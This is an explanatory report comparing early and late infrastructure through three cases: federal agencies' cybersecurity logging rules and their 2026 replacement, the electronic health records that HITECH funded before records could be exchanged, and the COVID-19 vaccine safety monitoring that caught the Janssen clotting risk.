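All of the same 23 agencies should have been at the top tier by August 2023. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) found that the only ones there that month were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Three more were at the basic tier, none was at the intermediate tier, and seventeen were still at tier zero, including the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA, and the Department of Justice, which contains the FBI.

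Seven of the other agencies estimated that they would reach the top tier between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no date. An official at one agency estimated that it would need more than nine years unless it got enough extra money to hire contractors for the additional work.

An agency scored zero if any of its systems fell short, so one that was 98% of the way to meeting the basic requirements got the same score as one that had hardly started. Officials called this scoring "all or nothing" and said they had made progress since 2021. GAO's count of compliant agencies doesn't measure how much logging the government gained, and GAO did not test whether agencies now investigated attacks faster.

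The three successes are a small but informative sample. Officials at two agencies credited work that began before the logging memorandum. The Small Business Administration had already started to streamline its security services, and the Department of Agriculture had been merging its security operations centres, which monitor its networks, to meet an OMB memorandum from fiscal year 2018. The National Science Foundation credited a better licence and close work with the supplier of its log-analysis software.

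The first two accounts support the view that early preparation makes a later requirement easier to meet. But this preparation was general, because the 2021 rule had not yet been written. Both agencies had put their security staff and tools in order, which would have helped with almost any logging rule. If the 2018 memorandum also covered other departments, as OMB's memoranda usually do, those departments had much the same head start and still ended up at zero. The explanations also come from the officials themselves, looking back on a success.

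### Late, or badly designed?

GAO recorded the reasons agencies gave for missing the deadline. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of whether an agency that had logged from the beginning would have had the same trouble.

| Obstacle | Agencies citing it (of 23) | Would logging from the start have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding or resource limits | 17 | Partly: the agency would have spread the set-up cost over years, but would still have running costs |
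| Too little storage | 17 | Mostly not: a day of logs takes the same space whenever logging began |
| Gaps in technology, or old and complicated systems | 12 | Largely yes |
| Too few staff | 8 | Partly: people must still read and manage the logs |

Storage is the clearest example of a cost whose size came from OMB's choice of what to keep and for how long. One agency was collecting just over 7 terabytes of log data a day and keeping it for a year, or about 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Its official told GAO that OMB's rule would require 70 terabytes a day. Twelve months of active storage would then hold about 25.6 petabytes, and a further eighteen months of cold storage about 38 more. An agency that had followed the same rule since its first day would have had to store just as much.

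One official expected to need a team three times the size to store and analyse the extra data. Some of that work was a one-off conversion, but most of the rest would continue for as long as the logging did.

For old systems, the delay in adding logging itself caused the cost. Someone buying or building new software can require logging in the contract, but an agency with a twenty-year-old payments system has to get records out of a product whose makers may not have planned for any. OMB's list of required logs might have been just as long ten years earlier, but agencies would have had fewer existing systems to retrofit.

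The deadline made both problems worse. Officials told GAO that two years was too short to secure money for staff, licences and tools. The short deadline is a fault in the rule, but breaches tend to produce such faults because people write the rules in a hurry and want quick results. The two kinds of cost are therefore hard to separate completely. If OMB had written a logging rule in a quiet year, it might have required less at first and allowed more time.

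The same executive order also required agencies to install endpoint detection and response software, which watches laptops, phones and servers for signs of attack. Like the logging, this was added to networks already in use. OMB wanted coverage of at least 80% of government-supplied equipment by the end of fiscal year 2023, and by August 2023, 16 of the 23 agencies had reported reaching that level. Under the scoring OMB used for logging, an agency with 80% coverage would have scored zero. Congress had also given CISA $650 million, of which CISA put $257 million towards this software and a related monitoring programme. The comparison is weak evidence, because installing one product on many machines is simpler than collecting logs from every router and database. But it suggests that a late start alone doesn't explain the logging results, and that a percentage target and central funding help.

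Agencies could also avoid some of the retrofit by moving systems to a platform that already kept logs. Cloud.gov, a government hosting service, advertises in *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance* that agencies using it inherit the basic tier without further work. One team builds the logging, and many systems have it when they launch. Under OMB's scoring, however, an agency that moved one system there would have stayed at tier zero if any other system fell short. The price of some logs also depended on the supplier. Federal News Network reports that in 2024 CISA and Microsoft tested free advanced logging with a few agencies and eventually extended it to all of them, almost three years after the rule had required more logs.

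### The replacement of May 2026

On 22 May 2026 OMB withdrew M-21-31 with immediate effect and issued a new memorandum, M-26-14. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) credited the old rule with improving basic capabilities across agencies, but wrote that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. Under the new rule, agencies are to decide which logs to collect based on two purposes, detecting attacks as they happen and investigating them afterwards.

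| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What to log | A long fixed list, by type of system | Enough to support a list of security tasks, plus whatever the agency's own plan adds |
| Searchable at once | 12 months for most logs | 6 months |
| Kept after that | 18 months in cold storage | Retrievable until 12 months after creation |
| Where | Forwarded to central systems | Storage may be spread out, if the agency's main security centre can reach it |
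| How agencies report | One tier for the whole agency | Percentage of systems at each level |
| Time to reach the advanced level | 2 years | 320 days after CISA publishes its guide |

An agency producing 70 terabytes of logs a day would now keep about 25.6 petabytes, with only half required to be ready for immediate search. Under the old periods it would have kept about 64 petabytes, if the eighteen-month period began after the twelve-month one ended. Whether the storage saved is worth the shorter history depends on how long attackers go unnoticed. The SolarWinds campaign began about fifteen months before its discovery, so twelve months of logs would have missed its start, but they would have reached back six months further than the best-kept logs that officials described to GAO.

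Reporting by percentage partly addresses the complaint about all-or-nothing scores. An agency with 98 of its 100 systems at the basic level can now report 98%. But each system takes its lowest score across five elements: inventory, coverage of its equipment, alerts, retention and protection of the logs. A system with excellent records and a poor inventory therefore still gets a poor score. OMB still expects every agency to reach the advanced level on all five elements.

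The memorandum is slightly inconsistent about how long agencies must keep searchable logs. Its minimum requirements call for six months, but its scoring table requires only three months at the advanced level, the highest that agencies must reach, and six months at an optional level above that. An agency could therefore reach the advanced level by the deadline and still fall short of the stated minimum.

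The more serious weakness is probably the timetable. Agencies blamed much of their difficulty on the earlier two-year schedule, which they said was too short to get money, and OMB has now shortened it. CISA published its guide on 20 August 2026, so the basic level is due on 18 December 2026, the intermediate level on 16 February 2027 and the advanced level on 6 July 2027. The last date falls in fiscal year 2027, and Vought was already defending the president's budget request for that year before a Senate committee in April 2026, a month before the new rule existed. The dates may still be achievable, because agencies start from a better position than in 2021 and have less to store.

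### What CISA asks for

CISA's guide, the Logging Reference Architecture, covers how agencies should collect, move, store, protect and check logs from office computers, cloud services, connected devices and industrial equipment (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*). It includes checklists and a template for the logging plan that each agency had to submit by 18 November. CISA has also encouraged state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators to measure themselves against it.

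The main idea of CISA's logging guide is that collecting a log is not the same as being able to use it. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) lists ways in which data from a fully connected source can still be inadequate for investigators. The data may arrive too late, have unreliable timestamps, lack key details, or have been reduced to a summary that analysts cannot use to answer their questions. For each kind of log, an agency has to decide whether analysts need to search it immediately, it can go in cheaper storage, or it must be protected against any change because it may serve as evidence. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports that the guide calls keeping everything in expensive storage for long periods "often unnecessary and unsustainable."

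CISA also warns against sending all logs to a single analysis product and treating its copy as the official one, as many organisations do. It says this gets expensive and fragile as volumes grow, and that the original detail may be lost if the product alters records as it takes them in. CISA prefers collection methods suited to each source, which feed into shared processing later. This keeps the shared part of the system small and the raw records intact, so a wrong choice of format is easier to correct.

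Agencies can expect some rework anyway. CISA has to review the guide at least once a year, and whenever it publishes an update, agencies have 30 days to revise their plans, 60 days to reach the intermediate level and 120 days to reach the advanced level. Frequent revision lowers the risk that a bad rule stays in force, but with deadlines this short, it may also keep a department with hundreds of systems constantly retrofitting them.

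### Withdrawing the old rule first

OMB cancelled M-21-31 three months before CISA's guide was ready. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026), Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, who worked in the Biden administration's cyber office, argued that this would give agencies a reason not to budget for logging or prioritise it for six months or more. He saw no reason why the cancellation and the guide could not have come out together.

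Leiserson's claim that "nothing" replaced the old rule is a little too strong. The new memorandum included its minimum requirements and scoring table from the first day, so agencies could start work on them. But no agency had to show any result until its plan was due in November, and no system had to reach a given level until December, 210 days after the old rule ended. The old rule may not have been putting much pressure on agencies when OMB withdrew it, because its deadlines had passed almost three years earlier and most agencies had missed them.

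In 2023, GAO recommended that nineteen agencies fully meet the logging requirements. As of May 2026, it listed all nineteen recommendations as open because none of the agencies had supplied enough evidence to close them. GAO will now judge the agencies against M-26-14 because the earlier rule no longer exists, so nobody is likely to establish how close they came to meeting the original requirements.

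The change also benefited agencies that had waited. An agency that spent heavily to keep thirty months of logs now has more storage than it needs, while one that did little avoided the expense. The first agency did have better records in the meantime, which could have been very important if attackers had got in. Even so, officials who remember this may be slower to comply with the next early or demanding standard, because they will reasonably suspect that OMB might relax it.

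John Harmon of Elastic, however, welcomed the new approach, telling CyberScoop that it gave agencies the flexibility to build logging around their own missions. Elastic sells software for searching logs, so it has a commercial interest in what agencies buy.

### AI in federal agencies

CISA's guide covers AI only as a tool for reading logs. Agencies may use it to detect attacks and rank alerts, but they should treat its output as derived data, keep the link to the original record, and have a person review any action with serious consequences. The main rule for agencies' wider use of AI is another OMB memorandum, M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025.

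M-25-21 applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. A model that helps decide who gets a benefit would count, but one that drafts meeting notes normally would not. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and write an assessment of its effects. If the agency cannot see a supplier's model or data, it must test the system from outside, for instance by sending queries and studying the answers. The agency must keep testing the system once it is running, with periodic review by people, to catch harmful effects and changes in the system or its surroundings. It must also train the staff who use the system, keep a person able to intervene, and offer a way to appeal.

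New systems must be tested before deployment, as those who favour early infrastructure would want. Agencies had one year to retrofit systems already in use. By 3 April 2026, they had to document that their high-impact systems followed these practices and stop using any that did not. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or interfere with critical work. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

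An OMB memorandum of March 2024, M-24-10, had required similar practices by 1 December 2024. M-25-21 replaced that memorandum four months after the deadline and gave agencies another year.

Unlike the 2021 logging rule, M-21-31, M-25-21 sets no tiers, retention periods or common format for records of what an AI system did. Agencies therefore avoid the storage bills that made M-21-31 so hard to meet, but two agencies that monitor similar systems may produce results that nobody can compare. In the spring of 2025, as the one-year period began, practitioners were telling NIST that they lacked agreed measures for monitoring.

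The rule also relies heavily on agencies' own accounts. Agencies document their compliance and must be ready to report it to OMB, for example through their yearly inventories of AI uses. Agencies also began by assessing themselves on logging, and GAO published a count only 27 months after the logging memorandum, when it found 17 of 23 agencies at tier zero. An audit of M-25-21 on the same schedule would appear in July 2027, more than a year after the deadline for systems already in use.

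## US health records digitised before they could be exchanged

The White House applied its 2021 logging rule to systems that agencies had been buying for decades. In health care, the US government paid hospitals and doctors to buy electronic record systems, set few requirements at first for exchanging records between them, and then spent more than a decade working to connect them.

An electronic health record (EHR) is software that stores a patient's diagnoses, medicines, allergies and test results. The software helps a second hospital only if the first can send the record and the second can read it and add it to its own records. Otherwise staff use fax or paper, or ask the patient.

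### Paying for adoption

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009 as part of that year's stimulus package. Hospitals and doctors could earn extra payments through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, if they adopted certified software and put it to "meaningful use". An individual provider could earn up to $63,750, according to *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to those who had not complied. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) ran the certification, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) set the rules for use.

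ONC's *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) put the payments at more than $28 billion by December 2014. Congress also gave ONC $2 billion for supporting work, including grants to states for exchanging records. *Perspectives on Challenges and Opportunities for Interoperability* puts total investment in records and exchange since 2009 at more than $36 billion.

The share of US hospitals with an electronic record system rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. Doctors' offices started from a higher base and gained less. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that their adoption rose by 61 percentage points between 2008 and 2021, compared with 87 for hospitals. Its definition of an electronic record changes in 2014, however, so the 2008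 and 2021 figures aren't quite comparable.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tested how much of the rise in hospitals' adoption came from the payments by comparing 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015 (Health Data Management, *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*). The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals it grew by 0.1 and then 3.3. Annual growth therefore increased by 11 points in the eligible group and 3.2 in the other. If the two groups would otherwise have sped up equally, the payments added about 8 points a year. That assumption is doubtful because they were different kinds of hospital and the ineligible ones had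 barely begun, but the gap is large enough that even a fairly large error would not eliminate it.

### What "meaningful use" asked about exchange

CMS planned to raise its requirements in three stages. Stage 1 focused on recording information in coded form that software could process, and its exchange requirement was light. A hospital had to perform "at least one test" of its software's capacity to exchange key clinical information, according to the rule's text as reproduced in Vistapedia's *MU Stage1 Final Rule*.

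For Stage 2, CMS proposed a much stronger rule and then weakened it (CMS, 2012). The rule concerned the summary of care, a short document that goes with a patient who moves to another provider.

| | Exchange requirement |
|---|---|
| Stage 1, from 2011 | One test of the capacity to exchange |
| Stage 2 as proposed | A summary for more than 65% of moves and referrals; more than 10% sent electronically to providers with a different owner and a different software vendor |
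| Stage 2 as adopted in August 2012, for use from 2014 | A summary for more than 50%; more than 10% sent electronically, to anyone; one exchange with another vendor's system or with a CMS test system |

Under the adopted rule, a hospital could send all its electronic summaries to providers that used the same vendor, exchange one message with the test system, and still get paid. ONC's *Meaningful Use Stage 2* had described the aim of Stage 2 as actual exchange between providers, "including across vendor boundaries".

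CMS had already delayed Stage 2 by a year for the earliest participants. A Modified Stage 2 then cut the number of requirements and lowered some thresholds for 2015 to 2017, according to the American Medical Association's *Summary of 2015-2017 Meaningful Use (MU) Final Rule*. Every provider was due to move to Stage 3 in 2018, nine years after the Act.

### Records without exchange

The American Hospital Association has surveyed hospitals about exchange since 2014. ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) gives the share of non-federal acute care hospitals that did each of four things.

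| | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send summaries to outside providers | 78% | 89% | 92% | 96% |
| Receive them | 56% | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Search for a patient's records elsewhere | 48% | 65% | 84% | 94% |
| Integrate what arrives into their own records | 40% | 62% | 78% | 79% |
| All four | 23% | 46% | 70% | 76% |

In 2015, 83.8% of hospitals had electronic records, but only 26% sent, received, found and integrated records electronically. Sending was common early on and was the only one of the four that the Stage 2 thresholds measured. Integrating is harder because the receiving software has to put each medicine and test result in the right place. Progress on integration has almost stopped since 2022.

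These figures somewhat overstate how much hospitals exchange records, because they include hospitals that do so only sometimes. Becker's Hospital Review reported that 43% of hospitals did all four routinely in 2023. The figure was 53% for hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 22% for independent ones.

*Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* measured the use of these features in 2,362 hospitals. On average, doctors entered 85.3% of medication orders by computer, while the average score for electronic exchange was 38.7%. The exchange score was well above the 10% CMS had asked for, but patients still noticed gaps. In a survey that *Do Market Characteristics Matter* cites, 32% of people who had seen a provider in the past year had needed to repeat a procedure, retell their history or carry a test result themselves because earlier records were unavailable.

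### How the products became hard to leave

Each vendor's software stores records in its own structure. To send a summary, the software has to translate it into a shared format, and the recipient's software has to translate it again. Developers had to show during certification that their product could do this at least once, but that did not show it could do so cheaply every day in a hospital that had customised its system.

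The format for sharing records also kept changing. Until 2014 the rules accepted either the Continuity of Care Record or the Continuity of Care Document. Rules published in 2015 required a version of a third format, the Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture. Two hospitals could both comply and still need to translate records between them. Some vendors also had their own networks. Epic, one of the largest, had included a network called Care Everywhere in its products since 2005, and it worked best between Epic customers.

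Castillo, Sirbu and Davis (2018), in *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies to promote health*, tested whether this pushed hospitals towards the locally dominant vendor. For each of 1,871 hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2013 survey, they calculated the share of hospitals in its region that used the same vendor. They estimated how that share related to whether the hospital sent care summaries outside its own system, controlling for size, ownership, location, local competition and differences between states.

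The odds of sharing were 5.4 times as high where every other hospital in the region used the same vendor as where none did (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.8). A hospital with a 50% chance of sharing when no neighbour used its vendor would have a chance of about 84% if all of them did. Few regions are at either extreme, and an increase of 25 percentage points in the vendor's local share would raise the same hospital's chance from 50% to about 60%.

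This pattern is expected if compatibility works as it did for typewriters. But the survey covers a single year, so it cannot show which came first. Hospitals that already worked closely together may have chosen the same vendor for that reason. Castillo and colleagues also found that hospitals able to send summaries in one of the standard formats had 3.2 times the odds of sharing, but they found no significant effect from state programmes to encourage exchange.

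Vendors could also make it expensive to connect or leave. The AHA (2015), the hospitals' association, quoted ONC's account of complaints that developers' fees made it "cost-prohibitive for most customers to send, receive or export" records or to set up interfaces, the links between one system and another. Healthcare IT News' *ONC calls out information blockers* reported that providers also complained about the cost of getting their own data out to change vendors, and about contracts with penalty clauses or clauses that cancelled a warranty. California Healthline's *ONC Slams ‘Information Blocking’ Efforts by EHR Vendors, Providers* adds that some vendors required customers to use proprietary platforms. These reports show the kinds of switching cost hospitals faced, but they are based on complaints and give no typical price for a switch.

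ONC defined information blocking as "knowingly and unreasonably" interfering with the exchange or use of electronic health information. The definition excludes ordinary technical difficulties and privacy protections that the law requires. Vendors blocked information, and so did hospitals, because patients are more likely to stay with a hospital when their records are hard to move.

Two surveys tried to measure information blocking by asking leaders of health information exchanges, the organisations that pass records between providers. Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017) received replies from 60 leaders, a 57% response rate. Half said vendors routinely blocked information, most often by selling products with limited interoperability, and a quarter said hospitals and health systems did. In a later survey, summarised in ONC's *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges*,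 55% said vendors blocked information at least sometimes and 30% said health systems did. High prices were the most common complaint about vendors, and exchanges reported more blocking in regions where more vendors competed.

The exchanges are well placed to see blocking, but they are not neutral, because vendors' own networks offer an alternative to their services. Exchange leaders also cannot always tell whether a fee is unreasonable or reflects expensive engineering. Neither survey checked the reports against the legal definition of blocking.

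### The repair

ONC told Congress in April 2015 that many types of information blocking fell outside federal law. Congress responded by prohibiting the practice in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. ONC's rules took effect on 5 April 2021 for a core set of data and in October 2022 for all electronic health information (*The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*).

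Enforcement took longer still. According to *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman, 2026), a law firm's commentary, developers and exchanges were subject to penalties of up to $1 million per violation from September 2023, and providers to payment cuts from July 2024. But nobody enforced the rules until February 2026, seventeen years after HITECH, when ONC said it was sending notices of potential non-conformity to some developers. The notices are not penalties, although they can lead to loss of certification or to fines, according to The Sequoia Project's *Industry Readiness for Information Blocking Enforcement*.

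By spring 2026, ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) had counted 1,792 claims of possible information blocking since the rules took effect. Patients made 1,096 of them. Providers were accused in 1,407 claims, and developers of certified software in 293. These are allegations, and patients who cannot get their own records have more reason to use a public complaints form than a hospital that depends on its vendor does.

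Blocking does seem to be less common than it was:

- The share of hospitals that perceived any possible blocking fell from 42% in 2021 to 19% in 2025, according to ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026). Vendors' prices remained the most common complaint about them, at 22% of hospitals compared with 28% in 2021.
- Among health information exchanges, the share reporting possible blocking fell from over 90% in 2019 to 71% in 2025. Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, adds ONC's warning that some of the remaining companies may be doing it frequently.

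The rules may have helped, but hospitals were already exchanging more before the rules applied. The share that did all four activities rose from 29% in 2016 to 62% in 2021, or 6.6 points a year, and by only 3.5 points a year from then until 2025. The decline in complaints therefore cannot show by itself that the rules worked. The slower growth doesn't prove that they failed, because vendors may have changed their conduct in anticipation of the rules, and growth usually slows as a measure nears its ceiling.

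One of the two main technical elements of the repair is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a format from the standards body HL7. It breaks a record into small units, such as one allergy or one prescription, which another program can request over the web, whereas older standards sent a whole document. HL7 published the first draft of FHIR in 2014, after most hospitals had bought their systems. *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in 2024, 70% of hospitals let patients reach their records through apps that use FHIR. The figure doesn't cover exchange between hospitals, which could be higher or lower.

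The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which went live in December 2023, connects networks to one another. A hospital joins one approved network, which passes its request for a record to the network of the hospital that holds the record. Each hospital then needs one connection instead of one for every partner, the same advantage that a shared log format gives. Joining is voluntary under federal law.

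TEFCA had carried about 10 million records by January 2025 and nearly 500 million by February 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *TEFCA reaches 500M health records exchanged*. ONC announced in June that the total had passed one billion. These totals do not show how many of the records doctors used. *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026) reported that the Veterans Affairs and military health systems joined TEFCA in November 2026, by which time it covered more than 110,000 clinical sites.

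Some regional exchanges have been slower to join. In a 2025 survey, 22% of regional exchanges were taking part and 24% were unsure whether they would, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* (2026).

Easier exchange has also made improper access to records a bigger problem. Epic and several health care providers sued Health Gorilla, one of the approved networks, and some of its clients, alleging that they used TEFCA and another framework to obtain records for profit. Health Gorilla denies this, but one defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted to improper sharing and settled, according to TechTarget's *HHS aims to strengthen TEFCA through greater oversight, QHIN reviews*. Epic itself faces two lawsuits that accuse it of restricting access to data. Mondaq's *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny Of Health Information Sharing* reports that more than 75 health systems have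 asked for independent vetting of participants and that ONC has hired an outside auditor. The government is adding oversight to TEFCA after the network has grown, much as it dealt with exchange after records had been digitised.

The rules are still changing. On 26 October 2026 the health department finalised a rule that eases software certification requirements, which it estimates will save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule is milder than the December 2025 proposal and that the department postponed its proposed changes on information blocking.

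### Could exchange have come first?

Defenders of digitising first argue that in 2009 there was little to connect and no mature standard for connecting it. In *Meaningful use* (2013), Furukawa, an economist at ONC writing about his own office's programme, blamed the poor state of exchange before HITECH on missing standards, fragmented institutions and competition. He presented the programme's stages as a roadmap towards wider exchange.

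The claim about adoption is strong. If 9.4% of hospitals have electronic records and those hospitals are spread at random, both hospitals in a given pair will have them less than 1% of the time. At 83.8%, the figure is 70%. The payments also saved years. If eligible hospitals had kept gaining 3.2 percentage points a year, they would have needed about 23 years to make the gains they made in seven, or about 12 years if they had sped up by as much as the ineligible ones did. These are straight-line estimates, and adoption might have accelerated without the payments. Digital records have since had other uses, such as vaccine safety surveillance.

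Hospitals could still exchange some information without full electronic records. ONC reported in 2015 that more than six in ten hospitals had exchanged some information electronically with outside providers, a 51% increase since 2008. That implies around 40% did so in 2008, when fewer than one hospital in ten had the systems HITECH later subsidised.

The claim about standards is right about formats. If the government had fixed a format in 2009, it would probably have had to replace it, since the accepted formats changed within six years and FHIR came later. The mandate might have ended up like the federal networking rule GOSIP. CMS also had some reason to be cautious in 2012. In the 2013 survey that Castillo and colleagues used, 311 of 2,737 responding hospitals could not produce a care summary. In 2014, only 56% could receive one. If CMS had kept its requirement for exchange across vendors,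 many hospitals might have failed it through no fault of their own.

Better terms on fees and contracts did not have to wait for a better data format. Congress could have made the subsidies depend on vendors letting customers export all their data at a published price, without penalty clauses, whatever format the data were in. This would have made it cheaper to switch vendors, and so to correct an early mistake. The terms would have had to be in the Act, because ONC lacked the legal power to stop most blocking by itself. It is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, because by 2012 CMS had written a provision specifically to encourage exchange outside vendors' own networks, and had then removed it.

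Testing was also weakest after hospitals installed the software. Certification bodies reviewed products before installation, and the programme required real-world testing too, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* describes the checks after installation as "never effective". A product could therefore pass its exchange test and then work badly in a hospital without any official check revealing it.

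Adler-Milstein, whose study credits the payments with the rise in adoption, said in Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) that the money might not feel well spent yet but would in a decade. The rise in exchange since then fits her prediction. However, CMS had paid out more than $28 billion before ONC reported to Congress on information blocking. Before spending that money, the government could have used it to bargain with vendors by withholding subsidies from products that trapped their customers. Afterwards it had to rely on investigations and fines, and it did not send the first notices until 2026.

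## Vaccine safety monitoring in place before COVID-19 vaccination began

When COVID-19 vaccination began in the United States on 14 December 2020, two of the three main systems officials used to spot side effects had been running since 1990, and the third opened that day. Officials were better prepared than hospitals had been with electronic records. Hospitals bought the records first and spent years working out how to share them.

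Vaccine monitoring in general, though, began generations after doctors started vaccinating people. In 1978, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, set up a programme to collect reports of problems after vaccination, two years after a swine flu vaccine raised concern about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Once monitoring existed, officials could use it for a new vaccine from the first dose.

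### Reports, records and text messages

Anyone can report a health problem after vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Congress required the system in a 1986 law, and CDC runs it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines. Shimabukuro, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Safety monitoring in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that manufacturers must report problems they hear about, and health workers must report certain listed conditions. Staff code each report in standard medical terms and ask for medical records if the event was serious. Both agencies get an updated database every working day. From 2011 to 2014, VAERS received about 30,000 US reports a year, 7% of them serious.

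A VAERS report shows only that something happened after a vaccination. VAERS doesn't record the people who had a vaccine and stayed well, so it can't give a rate by itself. Analysts partly compensate by comparing reports about one vaccine with reports about others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports about a new vaccine mention seizures, against 20 of 10,000 reports about other vaccines. The shares are 1% and 0.2%, a ratio of 5. Analysts investigate further when the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports about the new vaccine mention the event, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but they still treat a link to the vaccine as only a hypothesis.

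The Vaccine Safety Datalink can test whether a health problem is linked to a vaccine. Eleven of its 13 participating organisations supply health records in a common structure, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. The records include patients who did not have the vaccine or who had it without any trouble, so researchers can compare rates. Every week they check whether particular conditions are more common after a vaccine than in a comparison group, and they investigate if the difference passes a set limit. For the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna mRNA vaccines, they followed 23 serious outcomes among 10.2 million members of eight health plans (*Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination*, 2021).

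CDC built v-safe, a phone survey, for the COVID-19 campaign. People signed themselves up and answered short questions daily for the first week after a dose. If someone reported seeking medical care, CDC staff followed up and completed a VAERS report where one was needed. *First Month of COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Monitoring* (Gee, Marquez and colleagues, 2021) reports that 1.6 million people answered at least one survey in the first month, when providers gave 13.8 million doses.

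### What a trial could have seen

The FDA authorised a third vaccine, made by Johnson & Johnson's Janssen subsidiary, on 27 February 2021. It turned out to cause thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), a combination of blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and a low count of platelets, which help blood to clot. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports 54 cases among people who received 14.1 million doses by the end of August 2021, or 3.8 per million doses.

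If a condition affects a share r of the people who get a vaccine, the chance of at least one case in a trial that vaccinates n people is 1 − e^(−nr). *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the larger of the two main mRNA trials had just over 43,500 participants. If a trial of that size gave half its participants the Janssen vaccine, n would be about 22,000, the expected number of TTS cases would be 0.08, and the chance of at least one case would be about 8%. Raising that chance to 95% would require vaccinating about 780,000 people. With an equally large comparison group, the trial would need nearly 1.6 million participants, 36 times as many as the mRNA trial had.

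*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that Janssen's trial included a case of a brain clot with low platelets, in a man under 50. But some participants in any large trial fall ill by coincidence, so a single case could not show that the vaccine was the cause, and nobody can estimate a rate from one patient. For an event this rare, people who say that developers learn what to measure only once a product is in use are right. No affordable trial would have measured the risk, but officials could prepare in advance to notice it.

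### Six cases, then fifteen

On 13 April 2021, 45 days after the authorisation, CDC and FDA recommended that providers stop using the Janssen vaccine. VAERS had received reports of six people with brain clots and low platelets.

CDC had counted 7.98 million doses by 21 April, most of which must have been given before the pause. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia* uses Finland's national registers to estimate a background rate of 0.18 cases per million people in any 28 days, or about 1.4 coincidental cases in 8 million people. The six reported cases were only about four times that, but VAERS never receives every case, so the true excess was probably larger. CDC had used similar reasoning with RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that FDA licensed in August 1998. The following year, CDC suspended its recommendation when reports of a bowel obstruction in infants were only approaching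 the number expected by chance.

American officials also had a warning from abroad. Doctors in Europe had recently described similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses related technology. American monitoring was therefore only partly responsible for the speed of the American response.

During the pause, physicians at CDC and FDA checked medical records while CDC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, held two emergency meetings. The number of cases depended on the date and on which clots the reviewers included:

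| Date | Confirmed cases | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2021 | 6 | Brain clots with low platelets |
| 21 April | 15, including 3 deaths | Clots elsewhere in the body as well |
| 25 April | 17 | The same, with two more brain-clot cases |
| People vaccinated by 31 August | 54, including 8 deaths | The same condition, after 14.1 million doses |

The count of 17 comes from Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*.

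On 23 April the committee compared the risks and benefits of resuming use of the vaccine. CDC's models estimated that resuming for all adults would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths in six months and cause about 26 cases of TTS. Resuming only for people aged 50 or over would prevent 54 to 257 deaths and cause two cases. The margin was narrower for women aged 18 to 49, among whom a million doses would prevent six deaths and 297 hospital admissions in a month and cause seven cases of TTS. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume for all adults, and FDA added a warning. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about women under 50.

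The warning did not noticeably change who got the vaccine. Based on a calculation from the published rates, women under 50 received about 23% of the doses both before the pause and between the pause and the end of August.

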